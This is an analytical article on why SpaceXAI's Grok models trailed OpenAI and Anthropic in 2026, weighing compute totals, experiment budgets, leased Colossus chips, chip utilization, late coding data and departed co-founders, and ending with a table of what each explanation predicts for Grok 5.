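SpaceX then expanded quickly, but so did the others. Epoch AI estimated that SpaceXAI had around 1.1 million H100-equivalents of computing power available by mid-2026, excluding Colossus 1, which was nearly twice the December figure. Epoch AI also expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple during 2026, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that it could quadruple. If OpenAI grew at a steady pace, it had between 3.0 and 3.5 million H100-equivalents by the middle of the year. SpaceXAI would then have had 31 to 36% as much as OpenAI, compared with 35% in December, so the fastest construction project in the industry had roughly maintained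 its relative position.

The comparison with Anthropic is less certain but more striking. Adding only the growth of Rainier to Anthropic's December estimate gives about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, the same as Epoch AI's mid-2026 figure for Colossus 1 and 2 combined. When SpaceX handed Colossus 1, with its roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, the totals became about 1.7 million for Anthropic and 1.1 million for SpaceX. Anthropic also had other new suppliers, so its real lead was probably larger.

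### Why experiments take more compute than final runs

These totals matter even though SpaceXAI had enough chips to train a model of Grok 4.5's size several times over, because the final run is only the last and often the cheapest part of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on research computing with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, the last two being Chinese developers.

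The rest of the compute goes to trying out ideas, generating training data and training models that are never released. Suppose a final run uses 100 units of compute and the developer has 50 ideas for improving it. Testing each idea in a 1-unit run takes 50 units. Ten ideas look promising, and testing those at 10 units each takes another 100. Two half-size rehearsals of the complete recipe add 100 more. The developer has used 250 units before starting the final run, and possibly more if some ideas needed a second attempt.

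Running only small tests would cost less but can mislead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that some inventions, including the transformer (the basic design of today's language models), bring larger savings as training runs grow. A developer that tests only at small scale could reject such an invention.

A company with a third of the computing power can therefore do a final run as large as its rivals', but with fewer experiments beforehand. OpenAI used about half of its capacity for research in 2025, or roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate. That was more than SpaceXAI's total capacity. Separate experiments can also run in separate buildings, so a single large site like Colossus 2 is less of an advantage for experiments, which take the most compute.

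This evidence has limits. Denain and Wu measured spending rather than FLOP, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. They had data on only three companies, and SpaceXAI's own split is not public.

The ranking of the models also did not match their developers' total compute. Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI and probably less than Google, yet its models led the Artificial Analysis index for much of the summer. The mismatch is bigger between SpaceXAI and Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 was close to Grok 4.6 on the index in September. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax together. SpaceXAI had about half of Anthropic's capacity, so it probably had several times as much as the two Chinese companies combined.

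One explanation is that catching up takes fewer resources than leading. Developers can copy published methods or train on a stronger model's output, and Epoch AI guesses that such training can narrow a compute gap several-fold. It does little to help a company overtake the stronger model.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that higher training compute explains 80 to 90% of performance differences at the frontier, while company-specific effects explain 14 to 18% of differences among models overall. The frontier models in its data span a 5,000-fold increase in training compute, so compute is bound to explain most of the differences among them. But when two models come out in the same month with similar amounts of training compute, a company's methods could easily decide which is better.

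### Did SpaceX rent out the chips that Grok needed?

The strongest argument for this explanation is how much computing capacity SpaceX rented out: all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. This left researchers fewer chips for experiments just as xAI was trying to run seven training projects at once.

Renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic does not explain Grok 4.5's performance well, because SpaceX signed the deal in the same month that xAI finished pretraining the model's base. Colossus 1 may also have been less useful to Grok than its size suggests. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report, says that SpaceX had struggled to connect it to the other data centers because of latency (delays in sending data) and mismatched chips.

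In Musk's own account, the company's lag in AI led it to lease out chips, not the reverse. The New York Times reported on November 23 that he had told staff in messages that the company was behind in AI and could earn more by renting out its chips. According to IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), he briefly renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete" in August. He also warned that anyone who wasted chips while the company was behind could lose their job. Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*, quotes him as saying that what counts is "revenue per GPU, not benchmarks". Measured AI also interprets the leases as partly a concession that Grok had underperformed.

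If Musk is right about the order of events, Grok's weak position led to the leases. The leases could still keep Grok weak, and they have grown. According to IT之家's report on Anthropic's November prospectus, Anthropic and SpaceX signed and amended several agreements between May and October. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month, up from an original $1.25 billion, once SpaceX has delivered everything, which should happen in December. At the roughly $8,400 per chip that Google pays each month, the increase would rent 220,000 chips, the size of one batch that SpaceX planned to add this autumn.

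SpaceX may also have supplied new chips to customers first, because they had contractual leverage that Grok's researchers lacked. Measured AI reports that Google could withdraw from its contract if SpaceX had not delivered the promised 110,000 chips by September 30, with a one-month grace period.

In May, Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for a short lease because it "might need it back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal*. That option will not help Grok 5 soon, because the current agreements have fixed terms that end in January and March 2027, followed by 90 days' notice. The chips would probably return between April and June at the earliest, after the period in Musk's latest forecast for Grok 5 ends in February.

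### Chips that wait

A cluster can also underperform because its chips spend too much time idle. If the leaked 11% utilization figure applied to all of SpaceXAI's chips in December 2025 and OpenAI achieved 40%, SpaceXAI's 615,000 H100-equivalents would have done as much work as about 170,000 running at OpenAI's rate. Its effective computing power would have been a tenth of OpenAI's instead of a third.

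That is the worst case, and probably an unfair one, because the 40% describes good training runs and OpenAI's company-wide average would be lower.

Colossus 1 is an example of how such losses arise. In the simplest form of large-scale training, every chip gets an equal share of each batch, and all of them wait until the slowest has finished. A GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so if the two share a run equally, the GB200 is busy only 40% of the time and idle for the rest. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but they then have to balance the load constantly. Colossus 2 has two similar chip types and should lose less time this way, so the problem is more relevant to Colossus 1 than to this summer's models.

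Chips can be busy and still improve a model little, and xAI seems to have had this problem too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes Grok 3 and Grok 4 as probably inefficient for their size. New training software can reduce the time chips spend waiting, but it won't fix a weak choice of data or model design.

### Late data and departed founders

xAI fell behind in programming before Grok 4.5 existed. In April, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some xAI staff were using Claude and other rival tools for coding instead of Grok. That also cost the company feedback, since engineers who work with their own model every day notice where it fails. When Grok 4.5 arrived with Cursor's help, The Information wrote that SpaceX was late to coding and agentic models. Musk compared the new model to Claude Opus 4.7, which was already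 one version old.

Grok 4.7's uneven results support this explanation. The model led in legal work and electrical engineering, came close in office projects, and trailed badly on the hardest command-line tasks. Missing data would produce this unevenness, while a general shortage of compute should lower most scores. But the hardest tasks may also be the ones that most need a larger model, so the evidence is not conclusive.

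xAI also lost the people who had built it. Musk founded the company with 11 others. By February 11, 2026, six of them had left, five within the past year, Fortune (2026) reported. Kyle Kosic, who had overseen infrastructure, went to OpenAI in 2024. Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start an investment firm, and Greg Yang left in January for health reasons. In March Guodong Zhang, who ran image generation, followed. Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). The last two left that month, as The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) recorded. One was Manuel Kroiss, who had led pretraining.

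The timing was bad. Less than two weeks after that report, Musk listed seven models in training at Colossus 2, including the base of Grok 4.5 and the two largest models the company had attempted. Engineers who leave take with them knowledge of failed experiments that may not be recorded anywhere else.

Musk, however, described the exits as part of a planned reorganization and said that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI had meanwhile hired two people from Cursor, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg. Grok 4.5 then scored 16 points above Grok 4.3, so the company was clearly still functioning.

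But Grok 4.5 is a poor test of how the company performs without the founders, because much of the work on its design and data must have come before March. Grok 4.7's base model is probably the first that the company pretrained entirely without them. Grok 4.7 improved on its predecessor, but rivals improved more. Many other things changed between the two models, and Fortune found the exact reasons for the departures unclear. Some of the founders may have left because the models were behind.

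### Was compute closing the gap?

Colossus 2 arguably succeeded in 2026. In January xAI had no model near the top. By August, after the site had quadrupled, Grok 4.6 was two points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, and SpaceXAI released three models in under 11 weeks at prices well below its rivals'. A developer short of chips would have struggled to keep up that pace. On this reading, the company needed more time rather than a different approach.

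The strongest evidence that scale improves the models is the jump from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, which was three times the size and trained with much more computing power. But Grok 4.5 also added Cursor's data and new RL tasks. Grok 4.6 then gained another five points on the same base model, through further training and better examples. That also took computing power, though probably far less than training a new base model would have.

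Low prices are weak evidence either way, because they may reflect an efficient model, a small number of active parameters or a decision to accept thin margins to win customers. SpaceX does not publish what it costs to serve Grok.

The autumn results are evidence against this reading. SpaceXAI had more chips in September than in June, yet Grok 4.7 scored only four points higher than Grok 4.6 at the same effort setting, and the leaders widened their lead on the harder index. Approaching the frontier is easier than passing it, because a follower already knows which ideas work. Musk, who can see results that outsiders can't, was telling staff by November that the company was behind. He may have exaggerated to motivate them, but he was also renting out more chips, which would be an odd choice if he believed that a little more compute would put the company ahead.

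### What each explanation predicts for Grok 5

| If the main problem was... | Then Grok 5 should... |
|---|---|
| The site's late expansion | Improve sharply, as the first flagship to use the enlarged site |
| Total compute | Narrow the gap at best, because rivals can still test more ideas |
| Leased chips | Get little relief before April 2027 |
| Idle chips and slow software | Train faster on the same chips, with signs of this already in Grok 4.8 |
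| Late coding data | Gain most on hard programming tasks |
| Lost staff | Suffer more delays and restarts, even with plenty of chips |

The evidence rules out some combinations of causes. The dates are enough to distinguish leasing from the other causes for Grok 4.5's base, but not for Grok 4.7 or Grok 5. SpaceXAI also probably had room for a larger final run of a 1.5T or 2.1T model, given the number of chips at the site.

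The effects of total compute are much harder to separate from those of methods and people. Running fewer experiments leads to worse methods, and losing experienced researchers leads to worse choices of experiments. Either would produce a model that is weak for its training compute. Low utilization has nearly the same effect as owning fewer chips, and SpaceXAI has published neither its utilization nor its research budget.

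A disappointing Grok 5 would weaken the timing explanation, but a strong one would be harder to interpret because SpaceXAI plans to change the model's size, training software and data at the same time.
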